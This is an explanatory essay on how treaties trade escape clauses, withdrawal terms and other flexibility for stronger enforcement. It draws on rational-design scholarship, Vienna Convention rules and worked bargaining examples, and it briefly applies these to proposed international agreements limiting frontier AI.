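# Escape clauses and flexibility as the price of joining treaties with strong enforcement

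## What treaties demand, how they are enforced and how they let states out

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. It sets out what each member must do, and usually also what can happen to a member that fails to do it and how a member can suspend its duties or leave. Governments negotiate these terms together because a state will view a strict duty very differently if it can suspend it in a bad year.

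Before joining a treaty, a state that expects others to enforce it against them can hold out for weaker duties, accept the duties but ask for a way out, or decide to stay away. Getting states to accept strong enforcement therefore requires concessions, and flexible terms are one of them. The same bargain now comes up in proposals for an international agreement on AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that under most proposals to limit AI development the limits would eventually end, and that some people see the lack of consensus on how they would end as a barrier to any agreement.

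Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, described most cooperation between states as two problems in sequence. States first bargain over which of many possible deals to adopt, then have to enforce the deal against the temptation to cheat. Earlier theorists had argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, since a cheater then has more to lose from retaliation. Fearon agreed that this helps enforcement, but in his model it makes bargaining harder, because the terms of a lasting deal matter more and each side has reason to hold out for better ones. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, concluded from this that easier enforcement can make an agreement harder to reach. They argued that a temporary right to escape softens the problem by making the first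 division of the gains less final.

In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, Helfer considers a state that wants a demanding treaty with many members. It can keep the group small and like-minded, or it can win over reluctant states with money, technical help or flexible terms. Helfer compares flexible terms to insurance policies. But if the terms are too easy to use, members will use them whenever a duty becomes inconvenient, and states that would otherwise have complied will have less reason to invest in complying.

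### Depth, participation, compliance and enforcement

Depth means how far a treaty requires a state to depart from what it would have done without the treaty, a definition from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). Participation means which states a treaty binds, and how many. Compliance means that a party does what the treaty requires, however little that is. Hard enforcement means provisions that impose a real penalty on a party in breach, such as a fine or the loss of trade rights. Automaticity means how far that penalty follows from the breach without a new political decision.

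A treaty can do well on participation and compliance but badly on depth. Suppose ten countries each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year, and each would drop to 95 tonnes anyway as its factories modernise. If a treaty caps each country's emissions at 95 tonnes, all ten join and comply. Participation and compliance are perfect, but depth is zero because emissions are no lower than they would have been without the treaty.

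Now suppose a treaty caps each country's emissions at 60 tonnes and fines it $1 million for each tonne above that. Only four countries join. Three meet the cap and the fourth emits 70 tonnes, so the compliance rate is 75 percent. Yet emissions are 130 tonnes lower than they would have been, with cuts of 35 tonnes by each of the three and 25 by the country in breach. Someone who looked only at compliance would prefer the useless treaty. But a shallower treaty can achieve more than a deeper one if more countries join. If all ten countries joined a treaty with a cap of 80 tonnes and kept to it, they would cut emissions by 150 tonnes.

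The fine shows how hard enforcement differs from automaticity. The country that emitted 70 tonnes owes $10 million. If the bill falls due as soon as the monitors report its emissions, automaticity is high. If the other three members must first vote to send the bill, automaticity is lower. The fine is just as large on paper, but they may vote against sending it to avoid a quarrel with a major trading partner.

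Depth is the hardest of these to measure, because nobody observes what a state would have done without the treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating this from conditions at signing or from the trend before it, though they concede that both methods are crude. In the example, an analyst who used the signing year's 100 tonnes as the baseline would credit the 95-tonne treaty with a 5 percent cut that would have happened anyway.

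### Why a state has to agree first

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, contains the general rules on making and ending treaties. Many are defaults that apply only where a treaty has no rule of its own.

States usually join a treaty in two steps, signature and ratification. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that signing a treaty that requires ratification does not yet bind the state. Signature shows that the state is willing to proceed, and it creates a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state consents to be bound by ratifying. The time between the two steps lets a government win approval at home and pass the laws it needs. A state that never signed can often join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Some treaties bind states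 on signature alone.

A treaty creates no duties for a state without its consent. Under Article 35 of the Vienna Convention, a state outside a treaty is bound by an obligation in it only if it accepts that obligation expressly and in writing. The main exception is that a treaty rule can bind outsiders if it becomes part of customary international law. Article 52 makes void any treaty obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force. Once a state has joined a treaty, it must perform it in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to.

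These rules give a reluctant state bargaining power because the drafters need the consent of governments that fear penalties. But a treaty can still require its members to treat states that stay out worse, through what are called non-party measures. The *Montreal Protocol* (1987), which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has an article on trade with non-parties.

### The rules on leaving

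Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state can lawfully leave a treaty by following the treaty's own exit terms, or at any time if all the other parties agree.

Under Article 56, a state may not withdraw unilaterally from a treaty with no exit terms unless it shows that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. It must then give at least twelve months' notice. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, describes this rule as an uneasy compromise among the lawyers who drafted it. One of them, Humphrey Waldock, had proposed an implied right to withdraw from alliances, trade treaties and agreements on technical cooperation, but not from peace or disarmament treaties. The final text instead left the question to be argued case by case. One party to an AI agreement could see it as technical cooperation and another could see it as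 disarmament, which is a good reason to include an exit clause.

In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that no state can withdraw from it. The committee reasoned that the exit clause was left out deliberately, since an optional protocol to the same covenant has one. The UN Secretary-General reached a similar conclusion under Article 54, finding that North Korea could leave only if every other party agreed. Helfer notes that a state that stops performing after an invalid exit is still a party and may be in breach.

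Article 62 deals with a fundamental change of circumstances. A state may leave on this ground only if

- the parties did not foresee the change,
- the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and
- the change radically transforms the duties that remain.

A state may not use the article to escape a boundary treaty, or to escape any treaty if its own breach caused the change. Finke suggests that the article might apply if a country outside an AI agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. That seems doubtful, because negotiators would almost certainly discuss such a rival, and the article does not cover changes that the parties foresaw.

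Most states that leave a treaty do so under an exit clause. Helfer counted 1,546 denunciations and withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. They were concentrated in 191 treaties, about 3.5 percent of the total. Leaving is uncommon but legally ordinary, and states typically give notice in a letter of two or three paragraphs without stating their reasons.

### Kinds of flexibility

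Flexibility covers any treaty term that lets duties bend, pause, differ between parties or end, and exit is its bluntest form. The table gives one real clause for each of seven devices. Some clauses come from the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, including the delay for developing countries in *Article 5*, from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). The others come from the World Trade Organization (WTO) *Agreement on Safeguards*, which lets members restrict imports in an emergency; the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court; New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia; and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

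| Device | Who may use it | When | For how long | At what cost | Clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escape clause | Any WTO member | After a public investigation finds that rising imports cause or threaten serious injury to a domestic industry | Four years, or up to eight with an extension | Compensation for the exporting countries, or equivalent trade restrictions from them | WTO safeguards agreement, Articles 2–8 |
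| Reservation | Any joining state, unless the treaty forbids it or it conflicts with the treaty's purpose | On signing or joining | Until the state withdraws it | Other parties get the same exemption toward that state, and may object | Vienna Convention, Articles 19–23 |
| Opt-out | A state joining the International Criminal Court | On joining | Seven years, for war crimes only | None | Rome Statute, Article 124 |
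| Grace period | Developing countries that consume less than 0.3 kg of the main listed chemicals per head | On joining, or later if they qualify before 1999 | Ten years | None | Montreal Protocol, Article 5 |
| Adjustable duty | The parties together, by a two-thirds vote with majorities of both developing and developed countries if consensus fails | At a meeting, after six months' notice | Until the parties adjust it again | The outvoted must follow the new limit too | Montreal Protocol, Article 2(9) |
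| Fixed duration | Both parties at once | When the term runs out | Duties last ten years, plus at most five by agreement | Each side loses the limits on the other | New START, Article XIV |
| Withdrawal clause | Any party | When it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests | For good, after three months' notice | A statement of reasons to the parties and the UN Security Council | NPT, Article X |

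A reservation is a state's own statement, which the law allows unless something rules it out, whereas an opt-out exists only where the treaty offers one. Under Article 17, a state can accept part of a treaty only if the treaty permits it or the other parties agree. The NPT lets states leave under a supreme-interests clause, a type common in arms control. A withdrawing state must give an explanation, but it judges for itself whether the events behind its decision were grave enough.

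The devices also differ in whom they protect. Helfer points out that a device one state uses alone normally reduces the risk only for that state, while one the parties use together tends to reduce it for all of them. It matters as much whether a state can pause a duty without leaving the treaty. Most trade agreements have an escape clause, but Rosendorff and Milner observe that some arms control agreements, such as those from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the Cold War, have none. A government that runs into trouble under such a treaty cannot lawfully suspend a duty temporarily.

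The table lists the consequences that treaty texts attach to using an escape clause, but practice can drift from the texts. Under the trade rules that preceded the WTO, governments used the safeguards clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994. Compensation and retaliation were supposed to deter misuse, but Helfer, citing the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, reports that they played a trivial role by the end of that period.

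### Flexible duties and discretionary punishment

Flexibility concerns what a state owes, while discretion over punishment concerns how the other parties respond when it fails to deliver. For example, a government that raises a tariff above the level it promised has broken no obligation if it has met the conditions of the safeguards agreement. Otherwise the tariff is a breach, and its trading partners may retaliate, complain or let it pass.

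The default law on breach leaves the response almost entirely to the other parties' discretion. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows them to respond to a material breach but does not oblige them to. A material breach is a repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. The other parties to a multilateral treaty can suspend or end it by unanimous agreement. A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any party can suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes everyone's position, as a secret arsenal might under a disarmament treaty. Even then, Article 65 normally requires notice and a wait of at least three months, and an objection sends the matter to negotiation or some other peaceful procedure. Drafters who want an automatic penalty have to write it into the treaty.

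Some scholars count unpunished breach as another kind of flexibility, because it gives states relief from rules that have become too strict. But escape clauses and tolerated breaches suit different states. An escape clause with published conditions lets a small country plan ahead, whereas it cannot count on its neighbours to overlook a breach. A great power may prefer to rely on such tolerance, since few governments are eager to punish it, and may therefore object more to automatic penalties than to demanding duties. A treaty can also combine escape clauses and tolerance of breach in any proportion. It might offer generous escape clauses and automatically penalise everything outside them, or impose rigid duties that nobody enforces.

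### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers use formal models to work out what self-interested states would do under stated assumptions. These models can show that it makes sense for states to accept enforcement in return for flexibility, and when such a bargain should fail, but not how often governments make one. Statistics on hundreds of treaties can show which terms appear together and who joins. They are subject to a selection effect, because states choose which treaties to write and join. A government that meant to behave well anyway is more likely to sign. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning the terms at random, though their participants have far less at stake than a government does.

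The records of treaties on ozone, war crimes, landmines, trade and weapons show what governments demanded and what they got in return, but each is a single case whose outcome has several possible causes. The most direct evidence on AI is what the United States, China and others have already signed or turned down, though those terms were milder than the ones in the strictest proposals. Draft AI agreements show which terms their drafters think states could accept, which is weak evidence of what states will accept.

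## The rational design account of flexible treaties

Much of the research on flexible treaty terms builds on a 2001 special issue of the journal *International Organization*. In its opening article, *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal argued that states deliberately design treaties and international organisations to solve particular problems. If so, someone who knows the problem should be able to predict the design, including how flexible it is.

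The rational design account assumes that states are self-interested, that they care enough about the future for cooperation to be possible, and that negotiating and running agreements takes resources. It also assumes that states are risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a certain gain to a gamble with the same average gain. This gives them a reason to want a way out of a treaty that might turn out badly.

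### Five design features and four causes

Koremenos and colleagues described institutions by five features:

- membership, or who may join
- scope, or which issues the institution covers
- centralisation, or how far a single body carries out tasks such as collecting information, settling disputes and enforcing rules
- control, or how members take collective decisions, especially by voting
- flexibility, or how the rules accommodate new circumstances

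They traced differences in these features to four causes. A distribution problem arises when several deals are possible and states disagree about which is best. Canada and the United States, for example, may know how many salmon their fleets will catch in total but must still agree how to divide them. An enforcement problem is the strength of each state's incentive to cheat. The number of actors includes the states whose behaviour matters for the issue and the differences in their power. Uncertainty can concern how other states are behaving, what they want, or the "state of the world", meaning the consequences of what states do. The value of a deal over the disputed Spratly Islands, for example, is uncertain because nobody knows how much oil lies around them.

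A simple measure of the enforcement problem is how much a state must value the future for cooperation to hold. Suppose two states each gain 3 a year while both comply with a treaty. A state that cheats gains 5 that year, after which the treaty collapses and both gain 1 a year. A state gains nothing by cheating if it values next year's gains at least half as much as this year's. If cheating brought in 9 instead of 5, the state would have to value next year's gains at least three quarters as much. The enforcement problem would then be worse, even though the states are just as patient.

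Koremenos and colleagues also distinguished adaptive from transformative flexibility. Adaptive flexibility lets a member deal with a shock while the rules stay as they are. The standard example is an escape clause, which lets a government respond to a surge in steel imports without reopening the trade agreement. Transformative flexibility changes the agreement itself, through a renegotiation clause or an end date that forces members to negotiate again. Commodity agreements, for example, typically have initial terms of five to seven years. The Antarctic Treaty has no end date. For its first thirty years, members could change it only unanimously, but after that any of them could press for renegotiation under majority rule.

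### What the project predicted

The project called its predictions conjectures because its editors adapted them from several existing models rather than deriving them all from one. Three of these conjectures concern flexibility.

Koremenos and colleagues expected that "flexibility increases with uncertainty about the state of the world." A state that cannot tell how a rigid treaty will turn out may refuse to sign it and lose the gains from cooperation. Being able to adjust the treaty after a shock makes signing less risky. But they expected states to avoid rigid institutions altogether if uncertainty is very high and the expected gains are small.

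Koremenos and colleagues propose that "flexibility increases with the severity of the distribution problem." This builds on Fearon's point that states bargain harder over a deal that will last. If the first division of the gains can be revised, a state has less to lose from doing badly in that round of bargaining. They cite a model by Busch and Koremenos in which, under certain conditions, a series of short agreements leaves states with enough future gains to lose that they are deterred from cheating, while avoiding the bargaining costs of one long agreement.

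Koremenos and colleagues argue that flexibility decreases with the number of parties. Renegotiation takes longer with more parties, and each has a chance to hold up the deal for a larger share. More members can also use an escape clause for purposes it wasn't meant to serve. Koremenos and colleagues note that commodity agreements among forty or so countries come up for renegotiation much less often than monetary agreements among the G-7. Large groups may instead use escape clauses with a central body to monitor them. The number of parties may make little difference to withdrawal clauses.

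These conjectures predict that an AI agreement among a few leading powers would be flexible, because it would have few parties and there would be great uncertainty about the technology.

Three further conjectures deal with enforcement. One is that "restrictive membership increases with the severity of the enforcement problem", because free riding gets worse as a group grows, and because a club that keeps its benefits for members gives them a reason to accept the conditions of membership. Punishment in a larger group also harms the members who comply. If one of three parties cheats, the other two have to suspend their own cooperation to punish it.

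"Issue scope increases with the severity of the enforcement problem", because linking issues lets states punish cheating on one issue by retaliating on another. For example, domestic pressure might push the United States to put tariffs on European wine if Europeans could not retaliate against American beef.

Koremenos and colleagues argued that "centralization increases with the severity of the enforcement problem", because the fear of losing future cooperation may not stop a state that gains a great deal by cheating. States may then do best to let a third party judge compliance and enforce the agreement. Koremenos and colleagues expected concern for sovereignty to keep such powers modest, but thought that even a body without them could deter cheating by exposing it.

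Duffield (2003), in *The Limits of "Rational Design"*, counted conjectures for only 16 of the 35 possible pairs of causes and features, and none links enforcement directly to flexibility. The framework therefore does not predict that states will demand flexible terms in return for strong enforcement. The distribution conjecture comes closest, because states will bargain hard over the terms of a treaty they expect others to enforce for decades.

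### How the predictions fared

Eight other articles in the special issue applied the conjectures to subjects such as trade, aviation, pollution and prisoners of war. The editors tallied the results in their concluding article, *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal 2001).

| Conjecture | Articles in support | Articles against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flexibility increases with uncertainty about the state of the world | 5 | 0 |
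| Flexibility increases with the severity of the distribution problem | 3 | 1 |
| Flexibility decreases with number | 1 | 0 |
| Restrictive membership increases with the severity of the enforcement problem | 0 | 3, two of them with qualifications |
| Issue scope increases with the severity of the enforcement problem | 1 | 0 |
| Centralization increases with the severity of the enforcement problem | 3, one of them with qualifications | 1 |

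The conjectures on flexibility were well supported, but one of the five articles cited for the first conjecture, by Rosendorff and Milner, is mainly a formal model of escape clauses and contains little evidence about real treaties.

The conjecture on enforcement and membership failed every time. The editors explained that institutions rarely expel anyone, so exclusion is seldom a real punishment. Exclusion can also defeat the purpose of an agreement. If German factories pollute a river that flows into the Netherlands, a treaty that leaves Germany out does nothing for the Dutch.

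Centralisation did better, but states did not hand power to an international organisation in either of the two clearest cases. In one, private firms chose arbitrators for their disputes. In the other, on European payments after the Second World War, the central actor was essentially the United States. European governments accepted majority rule in the payments union's managing board, but each could still veto the board's decisions in a separate body.

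Mitchell and Keilbach's article on pollution most directly addresses what it takes to get states to accept enforcement. When some states pollute and others suffer the harm, the polluters know that any sanctions will fall on them, so they try to block an agreement with sanctions or refuse to join it. The victims can pay them instead, as the Netherlands paid France to reduce pollution of the Rhine. Mitchell and Keilbach also found that both sides may prefer rigid rules to flexible ones when each side's benefit depends on the other carrying out the exact terms of an exchange.

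Morrow's article on prisoners of war gave a different reason for flexible rules. It is hard to establish what happened on a battlefield and who was responsible, so responding to every apparent violation would punish states by mistake and set off cycles of retaliation. The same reasoning would count against automatic penalties wherever monitors often make mistakes.

Koremenos and colleagues admitted that they could not say when states would choose one solution over another, such as flexibility over a wider scope, and that they had not addressed whether the designs worked. They also warned of selection bias, since an author who studies a flexible treaty made under high uncertainty learns nothing about uncertain situations that produced rigid treaties.

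### Objections to the framework and its tests

In an invited response in the same issue, Alexander Wendt, a political scientist who stresses the role of shared ideas, argued that in areas such as human rights, states follow their sense of what is appropriate and will therefore prefer rigid rules. No human rights treaty makes an exception for mass murder, for example. The editors replied that in an early random sample of 149 agreements, 24 percent of human rights agreements had escape clauses, against 5.4 percent of economic ones. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lends some support to both sides, since it lets governments suspend many rights in an emergency but never the ban on torture. Ideas about what is acceptable may therefore determine which duties can be flexible at all.

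Wendt also objected that the project treated uncertainty as a set of known outcomes with known probabilities. The editors accepted this, but argued that states usually negotiate a shared understanding of a problem before they build extensive institutions to deal with it. That is less reassuring for AI, where governments may have to act before they agree on what the dangers are.

Wendt also doubted that designers' intentions explain how institutions turn out. Institutions may evolve by trial and error, and even a carefully designed one may rest on mistaken principles. The editors answered that governments learn from such accidents, copying what works and changing what does not. This answer is plausible for trade, where governments have had decades of practice, but less so for a first treaty on a new technology.

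Duffield accepted the project's rationalist approach but criticised its execution. He thought the framework left out states' interests, power and ideas, and the institutions they already had. The editors had argued that leaving out power need not bias the results, because it was not clearly correlated with the causes they did include. Duffield disagreed, because a state's power affects how much it worries about others gaining more than it does and how badly it suffers if another state cheats.

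The measurements were also loose. Several authors recorded only whether uncertainty or a distribution problem was present. Some uncertainty is always present in world politics, so its presence cannot explain why one treaty is more flexible than another. Duffield judged that at best two or three of the eight articles offered a systematic test. If he is right, five results in favour of the uncertainty conjecture are weaker evidence than they seem.

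### The test on a random sample

Koremenos later built a data set that addresses some of these complaints. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* (2016), describes a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, drawn from the United Nations Treaty Series. One team of coders recorded the problems each agreement addressed and another recorded its terms, so that knowing the terms would not influence how the problems were coded. Most of the figures below come from that chapter, and those on escape and withdrawal clauses come from *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016).

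| Term | Share of agreements |
| --- | --- |
| Escape clause | 19 percent |
| Withdrawal clause | 70 percent |
| Limited duration | Over 80 percent of economic agreements, just over half of environmental ones |
| Formal punishment | Almost half of economic and human rights agreements, far fewer environmental and security ones |
| Monitoring | Just over half |
| Dispute settlement | About half |

Only 13 agreements, around 6 percent, had no escape clause, withdrawal clause or end date. Most agreements therefore offer some way out, but fairly few let a member pause a duty while staying in the treaty.

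Economic agreements provide for formal punishment more often than environmental agreements do, and they also more often have an end date. This pattern hints that states accept stronger enforcement in exchange for flexibility, but the two areas differ in many other ways. A proper test would compare agreements on similar problems.

*(Re)discovering the continent* also revises the 2001 framework. Koremenos now treats each kind of flexibility as a response to a different problem, with end dates addressing uncertainty about who will gain. In the chapter's example, the NPT, the United States and the Soviet Union argued with the non-nuclear states over how long the treaty should last, and compromised on a limited term. Koremenos rejects the view that flexible terms simply soften a treaty, because many contain their own restrictions, such as requiring states to get approval before using an escape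 clause.

The book also accounts for differences in power. When some parties are much stronger than others, one-sided rules on monitoring and punishment are common, but weighted voting is not. The data do not resolve all of Duffield's objections, however, because the coders still rated each problem only as high or low.

Many agreements that seem to need a punishment clause have none. Koremenos (2011) asked why the NPT has no punishment terms while the International Coffee Agreements of the 1960s set them out in great detail, and argued that states sometimes omit such terms on purpose and punish informally. The published version of that study used a model to predict which agreements should contain enforcement terms, then treated any that lacked such terms as candidates for informal punishment. Because this could turn any failed prediction into support for the theory, Koremenos included case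 studies in which informal punishment did occur. If the argument is right, more states face penalties than the share of treaties with formal punishment suggests, but the informal penalties are unlikely to be automatic.

### Exit terms and notice periods

Withdrawal clauses differ mainly in how long a state must wait to leave. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, found exit clauses in 60 percent of the 142 agreements they studied. According to Helfer, nearly all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. The notice period was usually six or twelve months, and some clauses also barred exit for the first few years. Most of the agreements were bilateral, and Helfer suspects that exit clauses are more common in treaties with many parties.

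Many bilateral investment treaties protect existing investments for ten to twenty years after the treaty ends. Under some treaties on the laws of war, a withdrawal made during a conflict takes effect only once that conflict is over.

Such delays can change the outcome. President Trump announced the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on climate change in June 2017, but the agreement barred exit for its first three years and then required a year's notice. Huikuri (2023) notes that the withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, one day after Trump lost the presidential election, and that the United States was out for 107 days. The bar covered only those first three years, so a government that leaves later has to wait only the year.

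Recent work again proposes escape clauses as a remedy. *The Breakdown of International Treaties* (2025), a law review article that covers withdrawals after adverse rulings, includes them in its recommendations as a way to neutralise opposition to a treaty.

### Earlier agreements and failed negotiations

The data set treats each agreement as the answer to its own problem. Copelovitch and Putnam have argued that existing agreements also shape new ones, and Duffield made a similar point about institutions. Creating a new body takes considerable resources, so states may reuse an old one even if it fits the new problem less well. A related claim is that the European Union's design has spread to other regions. Koremenos replies in *(Re)discovering the continent* that the sampled agreements arose far more independently of each other. But the same chapter reports that states usually delegate punishment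 to an organisation that already exists, so what they can agree on depends partly on which organisations are available.

The sample also contains only agreements that entered into force, a problem Koremenos discusses in an appendix to the book. The sample therefore omits any negotiation that collapsed because a major power refused automatic penalties.

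## Models of escape clauses and what using them should cost

The rational design project predicted that uncertain states would want flexible treaties, but not what a state should have to give up to use that flexibility. Requiring too little for a pause encourages the overuse that Helfer warned of, while requiring too much may drive a government to break the treaty in a bad year. Rosendorff and Milner modeled trade agreements to find a requirement between these extremes.

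### Bargaining over a fee and then living with it

In the model, two identical countries that trade with each other first negotiate a fee for using the escape clause, then set their trade barriers each year. Each government wants high barriers at home, which please its own firms, and low barriers abroad. Trade is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government does better by raising its barriers whatever the other does, but both do worse if both raise them.

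Firms in each country press their government for protection, and the strength of this pressure varies unpredictably from year to year. Each year a government learns how strong the pressure is at home but not abroad. It can then keep its barriers low, raise them under the escape clause and pay the fee, or raise them without paying. If either government raises them without paying, both return to high barriers permanently.

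A government keeps its barriers low if it would gain less than the fee by raising them. If it would gain more, it raises them and pays the fee, as long as the treaty's future is worth at least the fee to it. If the future is worth less than the fee, it abandons the treaty. Both governments can work out in advance what the treaty would be worth at each possible fee, and because they are identical, they agree on the fee that is best for both.

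Rosendorff and Milner draw three conclusions:

- When governments cannot foresee domestic pressure, a treaty with a well-priced escape clause is at least as good for both as one without.
- Using the clause must cost something, but not so much that a government would rather abandon the treaty.
- An escape clause makes a treaty easier to conclude in the first place.

A government pays the fee without being forced to, to show that it intends to return to compliance. An organisation such as the WTO only has to confirm to the other members that the government has paid. The fee is thus the price of a lawful pause in compliance rather than a fine for a breach. But governments pay it only because the treaty would collapse if they didn't.

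### A worked example

Suppose two states each gain 10 a year from the other's restraint. Restraint normally costs a state 4, but each year there is a one-in-ten chance that it costs 70. Each state values a gain next year at 0.9 times the same gain this year, so a steady gain of 1 a year is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Without a treaty, neither state restrains itself and both get 0.

Suppose a treaty could force both states to comply every year. Each would lose an average of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 70 = 10.6 a year from restraint and gain 10. The net loss of 0.6 a year would make the treaty worth −6 to each state, so neither would join, even though both would benefit in nine years out of ten.

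If nobody can force them to comply, a state will break the treaty in its first bad year. Suppose the treaty then ends. While it lasts, a state gains 10 whenever its partner has a normal year, an average of 9, and pays 4 whenever it has a normal year itself, an average of 3.6. That leaves 5.4 a year. The treaty survives a given year only if both states have a normal one, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Its value V is therefore

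V = 5.4 + 0.9 × 0.81 × V, so V = 5.4 / 0.271 ≈ 19.9.

Both states would join this treaty, but it would last only about five years on average.

With an escape clause, a state in a bad year can skip its restraint by paying its partner a fee, and the treaty continues. Each state expects to receive as much in fees as it pays, so each still nets 5.4 a year. Because the treaty never ends, it is worth 5.4 / 0.1 = 54 to each state.

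This works only if the fee is more than 4 and no more than 48.6. If the fee were 3, both states would pay it even in normal years to save 4, so neither would ever show restraint and the treaty would be worth nothing. A state that leaves in a bad year loses the treaty's value from next year on, which is 0.9 × 54 = 48.6, so it won't pay more than that to stay. If the fee were 60, it would leave, and the treaty would again be worth 19.9.

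| Arrangement | Value to each state |
| --- | --- |
| Forced compliance with no escape | −6 |
| No treaty, or an escape fee below 4 | 0 |
| Treaty that ends at the first bad year | 19.9 |
| Treaty suspended for two years after each bad year | 40.8 |
| Escape fee between 4 and 48.6, paid to the partner | 54 |

The two-year suspension is a milder punishment. Rosendorff and Milner note that George Downs and David Rocke had shown that punishments of limited length can also support cooperation. In the example, a one-year suspension would be too short to deter cheating in normal years, but two years would be enough. The states would still lose two years of gains after every breach, whereas an escape fee only moves money from one state to the other.

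The treaty's value and the highest workable fee both depend on who gets the fee. In Rosendorff and Milner's own model, the user loses the fee but the partner does not receive it, as when a government bears the legal and political burden of a long procedure. If the partner did not receive the fee in the example either, the treaty would be worth 54 minus the fee. The highest workable fee would fall to about 25.6, because a state that stays in the treaty also expects to pay the fee again in later bad years.

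The example has only two possible costs of restraint, so any fee in the range leads to the same behaviour, but with more possible costs the choice of fee would matter. If restraint sometimes cost 30, a state facing a fee of 40 would comply, bearing a cost of 30 to give its partner a benefit of only 10. A fee of 10 would avoid this waste and fully compensate the partner. Rosendorff and Milner compare their argument to the legal theory of efficient breach, which holds that the law should let a party break a contract and pay damages when performing it would cost more than it is worth.

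They also claim that an escape clause can sustain cooperation however little states care about the future, if the fee is low enough. This claim is weaker than it sounds because they count paying the fee as cooperation. If the states in the example valued next year's gains at only 0.4 of this year's, the treaty's future would be worth 3.6. The states would refuse to pay a fee higher than that, but any fee they would pay would be too low to stop them from using the clause every year.

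### Surer enforcement and the first bargain

Fearon's model of bargaining followed by enforcement shows why such a treaty can be hard to reach. Two states can choose between two deals, and each holds out for the one it prefers, even though neither benefits from a deal until they agree.

The states have a reason to hold out only when they could enforce both deals. If they could enforce neither, they would have no reason to negotiate seriously, and if they could enforce only one, they would settle on it at once. Better monitoring shortens the time that cheating goes unnoticed, which can make the other deal enforceable too and so turn a quick settlement into a long dispute.

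When both deals are enforceable and neither state gives in immediately, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

Here x and y are one state's share of an annual gain of 1 under its better and worse deal, c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without a deal, and r is the rate at which states discount the future. If x is 0.6, y is 0.4, and c₁ and c₂ are both 0.1, the expected delay is 0.2 / r, which is two years if r is 10 percent and ten years if r is 2 percent. More patient states hold out for longer because the better deal is worth more to them and they lose less by waiting.

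The formula includes neither the size of the penalty for cheating nor the quality of monitoring, so once both deals are enforceable, strengthening enforcement further does not lengthen the delay. Fearon's model therefore implies that stronger enforcement makes bargaining harder only when it makes more deals credible or makes states expect a deal to last.

Rosendorff and Milner argue that an escape clause makes the initial bargain easier to reach, partly because states do not know in advance who will need the clause most. But their formal proof shows only that states with an escape clause can sustain cooperation at more levels of patience, which concerns enforcement. The two countries in their model are identical and have nothing to disagree about, so the model doesn't really test whether the clause makes bargaining easier.

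They acknowledge that unequal countries would want different fees. A country that can absorb shocks easily would want a high fee, and one whose government gives in easily to special interests would want a low one. Suppose that one state in the example has a bad year one time in ten and the other three times in ten. With a fee of 5, the treaty is worth 44 to the steadier state and 52 to the more vulnerable one. With a fee of 15, it is worth 64 and 32. The total is 96 either way, so the fee only affects how the gains are divided, and each state could hold out for the fee it prefers, as in Fearon's model. The range of workable fees is also narrower, since the vulnerable state would leave the treaty in a bad year if the fee were more than about 20.

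Real trade talks fit this less optimistic account. Rosendorff and Milner report that rules on antidumping duties, which are tariffs on goods that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices, held up agreement in both the North American trade talks and the Uruguay Round that created the WTO. They also cite trade scholars who believe that many governments would never have signed without such safeguards. Both could be true, since an escape clause can make an unacceptable treaty acceptable, as in the example, and still give governments something new to argue about.

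### When only the government knows how bad its year is

A state may falsely claim to be in trouble so that it can use an escape clause. Bagwell and Staiger's *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (2005) models governments that know the political pressure they face but cannot prove it to others. They agree on a tariff limit for normal times and a higher limit for emergencies. If governments give up nothing by declaring an emergency, every government that wants a tariff above the normal limit will declare one. The emergency limit is then the only real limit, and the clause is no better than a single well-chosen limit.

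Bagwell and Staiger consider several ways to discourage false claims of an emergency. A treaty could require any government that declares an emergency to charge exactly the emergency tariff. If that tariff is higher than a government under mild pressure would want, only governments under severe pressure will use the clause. But most of those governments will also end up with a higher tariff than they want, which hurts their trading partners as well.

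Payments to the partner work better. If governments are patient enough, payments that rise with the tariff can lead every government to choose the tariff that is best for the two countries together. This casts doubt on the WTO's ban on voluntary export restraints, in which an exporting country agrees to limit its sales. These restraints compensate the exporter by raising the price it receives for each item.

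A treaty can also make governments wait before they use the clause again. Under the WTO's rules, a government that protects an industry for three years cannot protect it under the same clause for the next three. This gives a government with a minor problem a reason to save the clause for a worse one. Bagwell and Staiger showed that such a waiting period can make both governments better off without any payment.

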